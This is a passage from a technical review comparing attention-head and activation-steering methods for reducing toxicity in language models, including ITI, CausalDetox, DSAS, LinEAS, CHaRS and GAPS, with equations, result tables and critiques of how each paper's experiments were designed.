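| 6 | 0.2327 | 0.2443 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 0.2577 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 0.2372 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 0.2392 | 16.1 | 30.5 |

Disabling heads from the causal ranking reduced toxicity steadily, while disabling heads from the probe ranking had little effect on toxicity and damaged the model more. This would be expected if many of the best probe heads carry information about toxicity without producing it. "Necessary" is a strong word for the causal heads, since the model keeps 84% of its toxicity score with the top 36 disabled. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random heads.

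Another experiment included random heads for comparison. With 36 heads and a shift adapted to each prompt, steering random heads lowered toxicity by 2%, probe-selected heads by 18% and causally selected heads by 31%. Probe accuracy is therefore useful for choosing heads to steer, though the causal ranking does better. The experiment again used the settings that suited the causal heads.

### Low toxicity from broken text

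The lowest toxicity scores came from settings that made most of the text gibberish. On ParaDetox, steering 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at α = 10 lowered the causal variant's toxicity from 0.4751 to 0.0109, a 98% reduction, but fluency fell to 0.45. Each text's fluency is scored 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means gibberish, so an average of 0.45 means that at least 55% of the texts received a 0. Steering 18 heads of Mistral-7B at α = 5 gave a toxicity of 0.0458 and a fluency of 0.30, so at least 70% of those texts received a 0.

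Even at the moderate settings used in the main comparison, the causal variant lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect for standard ITI.

The effect may also shrink in larger models. The researchers tried four settings of a method they label "ITI (corrected)" on Vicuna-13B. The best setting lowered toxicity by only 4%, from 0.2127 to 0.2038, and one raised it slightly. These results are weak support for the researchers' claim that they confirm CausalDetox works at larger sizes.

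### A different shift for each prompt

A constant shift treats a slur and a polite stereotype alike. The local version of CausalDetox builds a direction for each prompt from the training pairs most similar to it. If pair j has similarity s_j to the prompt, the direction for a head is

$$v_{\text{local}} = \sum_j w_j\left(z_j^{\text{harmless}} - z_j^{\text{toxic}}\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\tau s_m}}$$

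where τ sets how strongly the closest pairs dominate. The method then blends this with the usual constant direction, giving the constant one a weight λ. This λ is not a strength.

With 256 neighbours and λ = 0.25, toxicity on ToxiGen was 0.1728 for LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 0.1829 for the constant direction, but the other four local settings with 36 heads and α = 5 all did worse than the constant direction. Raising λ to 0.5 gave 0.2107, which is worse than both λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 (the constant direction). Noise is a simpler explanation for this than a real effect of blending. Directions from ToxiGen worked as well on ParaDetox as ParaDetox's own (0.3634 against 0.3640 for LLaMA-3-8B), which weakens the case for tailoring directions to the input.

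Wang and colleagues tested whether the pairing matters by shuffling the harmless sentences among the retrieved neighbours, and toxicity returned to 0.2482, almost its original level. But their formula for this test is an unweighted average, which shuffling does not change. Even with the weights w, the average should change little unless a few neighbours have most of the weight. Either the experiment differed from its description or something other than the pairing caused the increase in toxicity.

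CausalDetox also has a fine-tuning variant, which trains the selected heads to increase their causal score S, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. This is meant to concentrate toxicity in a few heads so that steering can target it more precisely. Training 36 heads lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.2499 to 0.2305. The constant shift alone lowered it to 0.1829, and combining the two lowered it to 0.1689. It is unclear why training alone helps, since its objective rewards heads for encoding toxicity and does not penalize toxic output.

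### DeStein: every head, with slightly different weights

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, skip selection and shift every head. They had GPT-2 large generate 10,000 texts, kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite them politely. From 20 of the resulting pairs they computed a mean difference z for each head, then added

$$(1 + p)\,\alpha\, z$$

to the head's output, where p is the accuracy of a probe on that head. The probe has little influence here. Accuracy runs from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe, so the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2, and the best head gets at most a third more weight than the worst.

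DeStein lowered GPT-2 large's expected maximum toxicity on RTP from 0.557 to 0.203, compared with 0.270 for DExperts. Perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8, which is about half of DExperts' perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296 and perplexity rose by 65%. Perplexity also rose on harmless prompts, and Li, Wei and colleagues suggest adding a toxicity classifier to avoid steering the model on those prompts.

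A smaller test on 100 prompts separates the contribution of the probes:

| Heads and weights | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by probe accuracy | 0.203 | 39.4 |
| All heads, same weight (p = 0.5) | 0.207 | 39.4 |
| Half with the highest probe accuracy | 0.262 | 33.2 |
| Half with the lowest probe accuracy | 0.315 | 31.0 |

Weighting by probe accuracy made almost no difference. The half of the heads with higher probe accuracy reduced toxicity more than the lower half, but even the lower half brought it far below the unmodified model's 0.557 in the main test. The ability to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 large is therefore spread over many heads, including some with low probe accuracy. In the original truthfulness experiments, by contrast, steering all heads worked worse than steering a selected few.

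### Head Pursuit: reversing what a head writes

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) choose heads by the words they promote. A language model has an output vector for every token, and a head that writes along a token's vector makes that token more likely. The researchers collected toxic words from the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct and took their output vectors. For each head, an algorithm picks the toxic word whose vector best matches the head's outputs, then repeatedly picks the word that best matches what remains. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that these words explain.

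They multiply the output of the selected heads by −1 instead of adding a vector. This changes each head's output v by −2v, so a head that is strongly promoting insults gets a large correction and an inactive head gets almost none. ITI would shift both by the same amount.

The table gives the number of toxic texts relative to the unmodified model. For the random controls, Basile and colleagues drew ten sets of other heads from the same layers and report the median:

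| Heads reversed | RTP, selected | RTP, random | TET, selected | TET, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Reversing 32 selected heads, about 3% of the total, halved the number of toxic answers on TET. Reversing random heads had almost no effect on TET and tended to increase toxicity on RTP. These controls are stronger evidence for head selection than the single random comparison in *CausalDetox*.

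Basile and colleagues did not measure text quality in this experiment, so broken sentences could explain part of the drop in toxicity. Their RTP prompts also included the instruction "don't say anything nice". The selected heads may partly carry out that instruction, and reversing them would then reduce how well the model follows instructions as well as how toxic it is.

Head selection may become less useful as models grow. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a similar search that counts toxic words among the 50 tokens each head promotes most. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the top five heads carried only about 10% of the toxic signal, and disabling the flagged heads worked no better than disabling random ones. That test used only 40 prompts, but its result is consistent with the weak one for Vicuna-13B.

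### Toxicity outside the heads

Attention heads are not the only source of toxic words. An MLP block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

$$m = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

Each neuron i compares the incoming vector x with a learned pattern k_i, and the better the match, the more of its vector u_i it adds. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, identified neurons in GPT-2 whose vectors promote toxic words. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and its output became less toxic. The toxic vectors hardly changed and could still elicit toxic text, but many tiny changes across the network were together enough for the model to avoid producing it.

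Apple's comparison also points to the MLP blocks, since both AurA and Mean-AcT reduced toxicity when applied there.

Head-level ITI can influence these neurons only indirectly, by changing the x that reaches them. Suppose a neuron adds toxic content whenever k·x is above zero, and ITI lowers k·x by 1.5. A prompt that would have produced a value of 1 no longer activates the neuron, but one that would have produced 4 still does, at 2.5. A stronger shift would prevent that activation too, but it would also move x further from its normal range on every harmless prompt.

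## Steering every token or only the toxic ones: Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering

ITI applies the same shift to toxic and harmless text, and on harmless text it can only do damage. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), which uses a small classifier in each layer to strengthen the shift on toxic tokens and weaken it on harmless ones. Within fixed limits on lost quality, ITI alone reduced toxicity by 35% to 62% on three models, and ITI with DSAS reduced it by 53% to 83%.

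Although the paper calls its baseline ITI, it is ITI-c, applied to the complete output of each attention block.

### How the gate works

DSAS uses three sets of sentences: a source set of toxic text, a target set of the text the model should produce instead, and a control set of text that steering should leave alone. ITI-c computes its shift from the source and target sets. DSAS then trains another classifier at each layer to tell source from control, and uses its output h, a number between 0 and 1, as a gate. If T(t; λ) is the steered version of a token's activation t at strength λ, the layer passes on

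$$T^{\text{DSAS}}(t) = \bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\,t + h(t)\,T(t;\lambda), \qquad h(t) = \sigma(\theta\cdot t + b)$$

For ITI-c, T(t; λ) is t + λv, so the formula reduces to t + h(t)λv. h(t) changes only the length of the shift from token to token, not its direction.

In a two-dimensional example, a token from an insult has activation (1, 0) and a token from a recipe has activation (0, 1). The shift v is (−0.5, 0.5), the gate's weights θ are (2.2, −2.2) and its bias b is 0. The gate outputs σ(2.2) = 0.90 for the insult token and σ(−2.2) = 0.10 for the recipe token.

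| | Insult | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ITI-c, strength 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| ITI-c with DSAS, strength 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 1.1) |

The gated version moves the insult almost twice as far as plain ITI-c does and the recipe only a fifth as far.

Nobody had labelled individual tokens as toxic, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate on the average activation of each sentence. They first reduced these averages to the five directions along which the averages varied most. This guards against overfitting, since a linear classifier can usually separate even random data perfectly when there are only 64 sentences and more than a thousand numbers per activation. Accuracy was about the same without the reduction, but training took much longer.

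DSAS works best at strengths above 1. The researchers think this is because one insult barely changes the average of a long sentence, so a shift based on averages is too small for the insult itself. On Gemma2-2B, they measured the distance between clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens as 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages. That figure is probably too high, because they used the gate to pick those tokens and kept only the confident cases, which widens the gap between the two groups.

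### The results

The training sentences, all from RTP, were 32 toxic ones, 32 non-toxic ones and 32 more non-toxic ones as controls. The models then answered the TET prompts, the s-nlp RoBERTa classifier scored the answers, and the researchers averaged four runs. They tried each method at many strengths and, for the table, chose the one with the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, both relative to the unmodified model.

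CAA (contrastive activation addition) adds the mean-difference vector. LinEAS, MERA, CAST and AlphaSteer are described further on.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| ITI-c | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| ITI-c with DSAS | 11.79% | 3.17% | 13.84% |
| CAA | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
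| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
| MERA | 13.23% | 4.61% | 15.28% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% | 6.89% | 16.32% |

The paper defines its measure as the average toxicity score "or fraction of toxic classifications", so these percentages could be either.

DSAS improved ITI-c, CAA and LinEAS on every model. Part of its lead over plain ITI-c comes from the choice of strengths. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ITI-c entry raised perplexity by only 2.2% and lowered MMLU by 1.6%, so a stronger shift would still have been within the limits. At strength 1, which exceeded both limits, toxicity was 12.05%. Linear interpolation between these two settings gives ITI-c a toxicity of about 15% at the limits, still well above the 11.79% with DSAS. The same estimate for Gemma2-2B is about 6%, compared with 3.17% with DSAS.

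In an appendix comparison that does not depend on the limits, ITI-c with DSAS at strength 2 did better on Qwen2.5-1.5B than plain ITI-c at strength 1 on all three measures. Toxicity was 7.22% instead of 12.05%, perplexity was 14.58 instead of 15.17, and MMLU accuracy was 59.1% instead of 57.2%.

These strengths can't be compared with those in the Activation Transport paper, where ITI-c worked best on the attention layers of Gemma2-2B at a strength of 8. Here, on the same layers of the same model, a strength of 1 raised perplexity by 13% and lowered MMLU accuracy by four points. Either Apple's researchers changed the unit, or the length of the shift depends heavily on the training sentences.

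### Damage that the limits miss

Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are harmless text, so the gate is meant to switch the shift off for them. A gated method can therefore apply a very strong shift to toxic text without exceeding either limit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not measure the fluency of the answers to the TET prompts, so some of the extra reduction in toxicity could come from the model producing broken text.

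The paper's own demonstration gives some reason for concern. It steers a model away from bananas instead of toxicity, to avoid printing offensive examples. Given a story opening about an old man in a forest, the methods without DSAS drifted into programming code or unrelated history, while the versions with DSAS continued the story. But given a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas, CAA with DSAS avoided the fruit by producing nonsense about numbers and text files. ITI-c with DSAS did better and switched to cheese.

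### Probe direction or mean difference

Plain ITI-c performs worse than CAA on all three models. Both methods add a constant vector to the same attention outputs, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the probe direction against the mean difference. Apple's earlier comparison of ITI-c with Mean-AcT was less clean because Mean-AcT also limits the range of activations it changes.

CAA's entries have higher perplexity than ITI-c's, which accounts for some of the gap. But at strength 1 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two methods had almost the same toxicity (12.11% for CAA and 12.05% for ITI-c), and CAA did much less damage, with a perplexity of 14.26 compared with 15.17 and MMLU accuracy of 59.5% compared with 57.2%. For this model at least, the mean difference is the better direction for reducing toxicity, as it was for truthfulness.

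That CAA setting also meets both quality limits, so the main table should have listed 12.11% or less for CAA on this model instead of 13.67%. DSAS still improves on CAA, but by less than the gap in the table.

Because it uses the mean difference, CAA on attention outputs is also closer to the original ITI than ITI-c is, although neither selects heads.

### Other methods that decide when to steer

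MERA looks for the smallest shift that brings a classifier's estimate of toxicity down to a chosen level α. If the classifier is σ(w·x + b) and c = log(α/(1 − α)), the condition is w·(x + v) + b ≤ c. The shortest vector that meets it points straight against w:

$$v = -\frac{\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b - c)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With c = 0 and w of length 1, a token that scores 3 gets a shift of length 3 and a token that scores −1 gets none. MERA is therefore ITI-c with a shift whose length depends on the token's score. It beat plain ITI-c on all three models but did worse than ITI-c with DSAS.

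CAST decides once whether to steer the whole answer, based on whether an activation's similarity to a condition direction passes a threshold. The best thresholds that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found had F1 scores of only 70% to 73%. On Gemma2-2B, CAST steered too rarely, and toxicity fell only to 14.07%, however strong the shift was.

AlphaSteer learns a matrix that turns harmful activations into a shift towards refusal and harmless ones into almost no shift. The matrix for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has about 12.8 million entries, compared with a few thousand for a DSAS gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest this size makes AlphaSteer overfit with so few training sentences. The test therefore suits DSAS, and AlphaSteer might do better with more data.

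The paper concludes that DSAS consistently outperforms all three methods. The table shows this for CAA with DSAS, but with ITI-c, the gate did not fully make up for a weak direction. ITI-c with DSAS had higher toxicity than CAST on both Qwen models, by 2.7 points on the larger one, and was slightly behind AlphaSteer on the smaller one.

### LinEAS and ITI-c with few training sentences

LinEAS, also from Apple, uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, with a factor and an offset for each number in an activation. Instead of fitting the layers one at a time, it trains them all together by minimising

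$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\tilde a^{\ell}_{ij} - \tilde b^{\ell}_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

ã contains the steered activations for toxic sentences, and b̃ contains the unsteered activations for harmless sentences. Both lists are sorted in ascending order for each layer ℓ and position j in the activation vector. Because the sum covers every layer, training penalizes a change in layer 3 that distorts layer 10.

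Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, compared LinEAS with ITI-c using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset. Each cell gives the toxicity rate on RTP and then on TET:

| Model | Unmodified | ITI-c | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00%, 23.09% | 1.87%, 18.16% | 1.50%, 13.88% | 1.07%, 12.70% |
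| Gemma2-2B | 4.00%, 13.39% | 1.17%, 7.15% | 1.60%, 7.76% | 0.73%, 4.02% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30%, 18.62% | 2.83%, 15.18% | 2.23%, 11.08% | 2.30%, 12.09% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92%, 25.16% | 2.97%, 20.68% | 2.25%, 16.04% | 1.88%, 15.39% |

ITI-c lowered the toxicity rate on TET by 47% on Gemma2-2B but only by 18% to 21% on the other three models. The small training set may be one reason for these weak reductions. Another is that Rodríguez and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for all four models. At that strength, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than a quarter of a point, so ITI-c had room for a stronger shift. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength for each model separately, again with 32 sentences of each kind, ITI-c lowered toxicity on Qwen-7B by 36%, twice as much as in this comparison.

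Oddly, ITI-c also lowered Wikipedia perplexity, by 5% to 10%. The Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages, so the direction from toxic to harmless comments may partly point towards encyclopedic prose. In the DSAS tests, which took their training sentences from RTP, ITI-c raised perplexity.

LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 4 for ITI-c and 16 for Linear-AcT. Its lead in this table also did not hold throughout the DSAS tests, where CAA had lower toxicity than LinEAS on two of the three models. CAA did very badly in the LinEAS paper, but there it acted on the residual stream. Steering every layer with CAA lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy to 27%, close to guessing, and steering only the middle layer left toxicity unchanged.

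The LinEAS paper also helps clarify what Apple means by ITI-c. It lists 0.06 million parameters for ITI-c on Gemma2-2B. That model has 26 layers, each with an attention output of 2,304 numbers, for a total of 59,904. ITI-c therefore shifts every number in every layer's attention output, which supports the same reading of the Activation Transport results.

DSAS and LinEAS can also be trained jointly. With only toxic sentences as training data, nothing penalized steering other text, so the gates learned values near 1 for everything. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the activations of control sentences. One version of this joint training lowered toxicity on Gemma2-2B to 0.91%, the lowest figure in their comparison, but on Qwen2.5-7B the same version barely improved on plain LinEAS.

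### Which tokens to steer

The gate helps because it distinguishes toxic tokens from harmless ones, not simply because it steers less. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the gate's training data. As the noise increased, the gate's output settled around 0.5 for every token, and the trade-off curve returned to that of plain steering.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested the effect of token choice more directly. They kept the direction, the strength and the share of steered tokens the same and changed only which tokens they steered. They took the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and applied it to the residual stream at one layer.

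When Gemma2-2B answered ordinary instructions, steering every token away from toxicity raised the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 41.2. Perplexity was 30.2 when a random half of the tokens were steered, and 24.5 when the half furthest towards the toxic side were steered. On RTP, choosing the tokens furthest towards the toxic side also lowered toxicity more than choosing at random, especially when only a small share of tokens could be steered.

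Eshraghi and colleagues object that gates like this one consider only the current token, and so cannot tell a brief lapse from a steady drift towards toxicity. Their alternative keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short of a target:

$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$$

The probability of steering rises with both the current shortfall e and this average. With β = 0.5, three consecutive tokens with a shortfall of 1 bring the average to 0.875, while one such token after two with no shortfall brings it only to 0.5. The gain over the simpler gate was small in the test on ordinary instructions, where perplexity was 23.9, compared with 24.5 for the simpler gate. This may be because attention has already carried information about earlier tokens into each token's activation. DSAS also benefits from this information.

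### Several directions instead of one

Slurs and threats may occupy different regions of activation space, and the best way out of one need not suit the other. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore replaced the single mean difference with several. Their method, CHaRS, sorts the toxic activations into clusters with centres a_i and the neutral ones into clusters with centres b_j. It then matches nearby clusters using optimal transport. During generation it blends the routes between them:

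$$\hat v(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)\,(b_j - a_i), \qquad w_{ij}(x) = \frac{P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}{\sum_{p,q}P_{pq}\,k(x,a_p)}$$

P_ij is the strength of the match between two clusters, and k gets smaller as the activation x gets further from a toxic centre.

Suppose slurs need a shift of (−2, 0), threats need a shift of (0, −2), and both are equally common. The overall mean difference is then (−1, −1), which moves a slur only half as far as needed along the first axis and shifts it unnecessarily along the second. If a token lies close to the slurs, with weights of 0.9 for slurs and 0.1 for threats, CHaRS shifts it by (−1.8, −0.2).

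On RTP, CHaRS lowered the toxicity rate of Llama3-8B from 4.80% to 1.23%, compared with 1.93% for Linear-AcT. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the rate from 3.43% to 1.03%, compared with 1.80% for Linear-AcT. The difference between the two methods on Gemma2-2B was within the noise. CHaRS had higher Wikipedia perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than Linear-AcT on all three models, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that it does not harm general ability relative to Linear-AcT. On Llama3-8B, perplexity was 9.85 with CHaRS and 9.32 with Linear-AcT. Some of the lower toxicity may reflect stronger steering.

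The toxicity experiment also does not test CHaRS with a single cluster, which would reduce it to an ordinary mean difference and show what the extra directions contribute. CausalDetox's neighbour-based shift, a similar idea, brought little benefit. Because the weights w always add up to 1, CHaRS cannot turn steering off on harmless text, so it does not replace a gate.

### Gates on single numbers

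DSAS scales the whole vector up or down. Even in a toxic token, some numbers in the activation may carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have typical harmless values. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two tests to identify such numbers and leaves them unchanged.

The separability gate is fixed in advance. It keeps a number only if its AUROC, the measure that AurA also uses, differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected from chance:

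$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{tox}} + N_{\text{harmless}} + 1}{12\,N_{\text{tox}}\,N_{\text{harmless}}}}$$

The posterior gate runs at every token. It models each number's toxic values as one bell curve and its harmless values as another, and applies the shift only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the toxic curve has a mean of 1, the harmless curve has a mean of −1, and both have the same width, only values above 0 get the shift.

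Fereidouni and colleagues used the mean difference in the residual stream of one layer and the same quality limits as the DSAS paper, except that they measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option. They sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic RTP prompts:

| Toxicity rate | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with the separability gate | 2.06% | 3.18% |
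| DSAS with the posterior gate | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |

On Gemma-3, the rate of 0.48% is 24 toxic texts out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone. The researchers chose the separability threshold on this same test, but the other four thresholds they tried gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%, so tuning explains little of the gain. On Qwen-3, the posterior gate did better without the separability gate. As in the DSAS tests, nobody measured how fluent the continuations were.

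GAPS also needs far more data. It keeps a number only if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven times σ₀. Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 examples of each kind, which gives σ₀ = 0.0058 and keeps any number with an AUROC below about 0.46 or above 0.54. With the 32 examples of each kind in the DSAS experiments, σ₀ would be 0.073, and the AUROC would have to differ from 0.5 by more than 0.51. The largest possible difference is 0.5, so GAPS would discard even a number that separated the two kinds of text perfectly.

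### What a gate costs

DSAS needs a control set, but this is a minor requirement for toxicity, since 32 harmless sentences are easy to find and the target set can also serve as the control set.

A gated shift depends on the current activation, so developers cannot store it in the model's weights as they can with ITI's constant shift. Computing the gated shift also slows the model slightly. When generating one text at a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 26.9 tokens per second unmodified, 26.2 with CAA, and 24.9 with CAA and DSAS.

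The more serious drawback is that the gate can miss toxic text. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the gates classified 76% to 80% correctly. A missed token can still receive some steering. If the gate gives a toxic token 0.3, a strength of 2 still produces 0.6 of the basic shift, and the other layers have their own gates. CAST has no such fallback because its trigger is all-or-nothing.

The gate only roughly distinguishes toxic words from harmless ones within a toxic comment. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared its values with human annotations of which words were toxic. A random toxic token got a higher value than a random harmless one in 70% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. That is reasonable for a classifier trained on whole sentences, but it means that many harmless words still get a strong shift and some insults get a weak one.

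Both checks used openly offensive comments much like the training sentences. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not test the harder case of politely worded prejudice, the kind found in ToxiGen. A gate trained on 32 openly toxic sentences could easily classify such text as harmless and leave it almost unchanged, whereas plain ITI would at least apply its usual shift. The RoBERTa grader was also trained on openly offensive comments, so it could misclassify the same text, and the results would not show the error.

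## ITI on models pretrained with more toxic text

Gates, clusters and causal rankings all change how ITI steers a given model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the steering settings fixed and changed the model instead. They applied ITI to small models whose pretraining data contained different amounts of toxic text. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

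At medium strength, ITI lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen by 32% for a model trained only on clean text, and by 83% for a model whose training data was 10% toxic posts. The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the other before steering but much less toxic afterward.

### Six training mixtures

All the models use the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of moderation. Li, Chen and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

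Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so a lack of it can't explain differences between them. But adding 4chan data also lengthened training, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. To test whether this affected general ability, the researchers compared versions that had seen equal numbers of tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are all only slightly better than guessing. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. The researchers report no equal-token comparison for steering.

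### Why toxic data might help

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. The direction for a concept that is rare in the training data may end up close to that of a common, unrelated concept, so steering along it affects both. If training on more toxic examples gives toxicity its own direction, shifting activations along that direction should remove more toxicity and disturb unrelated concepts less.

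Li, Chen and colleagues measure this overlap as entanglement. If each concept i has a direction v_i of length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. Suppose the toxicity direction's closest neighbour is a direction for politics. If the entanglement is 0.8, shifting the activation by 5 away from toxicity also moves it by 4 along the politics direction, compared with 1.5 if the entanglement is 0.3.

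The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny transformer with only four numbers in its residual stream. Its training data came from three artificial sequence generators with four patterns each, so it had to fit twelve directions into four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable in that case. For N directions in M dimensions, the table of all their dot products has at most M non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to N. The squares of its entries must therefore add up to at least N²/M. Removing the N ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining N(N − 1) entries gives

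$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

The researchers then varied how much data one of the generators contributed, training ten models for each amount. When its data was scarce, its patterns were more entangled than those of the other generators. As the amount increased, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8, which still meant heavy overlap.

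### What the probes found

For the language models, Li, Chen and colleagues measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement. They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token of each of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, using human ratings as labels. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher for the model pretrained with 25% toxic data than for the one with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was clearest among the most accurate heads, which ITI selects.

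The difference is small, and it is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The heads of one model are not independent observations, because they share a training run and were tested on the same texts. High accuracy also doesn't imply low entanglement, since a direction can separate toxic from harmless text well and still overlap with the direction of another concept. The paper measured entanglement only in the toy experiment, although its abstract describes toxicity as less entangled in the Olmo models.

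The researchers also trained probes on the residual stream and looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model without 4chan data and 11 for the model with it. Most of the tokens in both lists are unrelated fragments.

### Toxicity before and after steering

ITI shifted 30 of each model's 384 heads at a strength of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). The models continued 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RTP, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. To measure damage, the researchers computed cross-entropy on ordinary web text. Each cell below gives the result without toxic data and then with 10% toxic data:

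| Treatment | ToxiGen | RTP | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40, 49.50 | 31.15, 46.08 | 2.60, 2.62 |
| ITI, weak | 36.30, 16.25 | 24.83, 20.09 | 2.63, 2.65 |
| ITI, medium | 28.31, 8.19 | 20.41, 14.28 | 2.72, 2.85 |
| ITI, strong | 19.82, 2.63 | 13.33, 7.11 | 2.88, 3.23 |
| Prompting | 32.12, 29.07 | 31.00, 24.84 | 2.62, 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27, 37.62 | 28.00, 25.78 | 2.68, 2.71 |
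| DPO | 38.86, 27.45 | 29.67, 13.02 | 2.71, 2.73 |

For ITI, the paper gives exact scores only for these two mixtures and plots the rest for ToxiGen. Without steering, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan data went from 0% to 20%. With steering at any of the three strengths, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, but stayed below the level of the steered clean model. The researchers chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it did best on ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen results slightly favour it.

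Probe accuracy alone does not easily explain the reversal. The model with 25% toxic data had better probes than the clean model, yet it was harder to steer than the model with 10%. Its stronger tendency to write toxic text may have outweighed the benefit of a clearer direction.

At equal strength, steering did more damage to the model pretrained with more toxic text, contrary to the prediction that it would do less. Strong ITI raised that model's cross-entropy by 0.61, an 84% increase in perplexity, and the clean model's by 0.28, a 32% increase. This may be because ITI's shift is proportional to σ, which grows as the toxic and harmless averages move apart, so the same α would push the activations further in a model that separates the two more widely.

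Linear interpolation between the clean model's results gives estimates for settings that do equal damage:

| Cross-entropy | ToxiGen: clean, 10% toxic data | RTP: clean, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5, 16.3 | 23.9, 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4, 8.2 | 14.7, 14.3 |

The advantage on ToxiGen is large at both steering levels. On RTP, it is about four points under light steering and almost disappears under heavier steering. Most of the evidence that toxic pretraining improves the trade-off therefore comes from ToxiGen.

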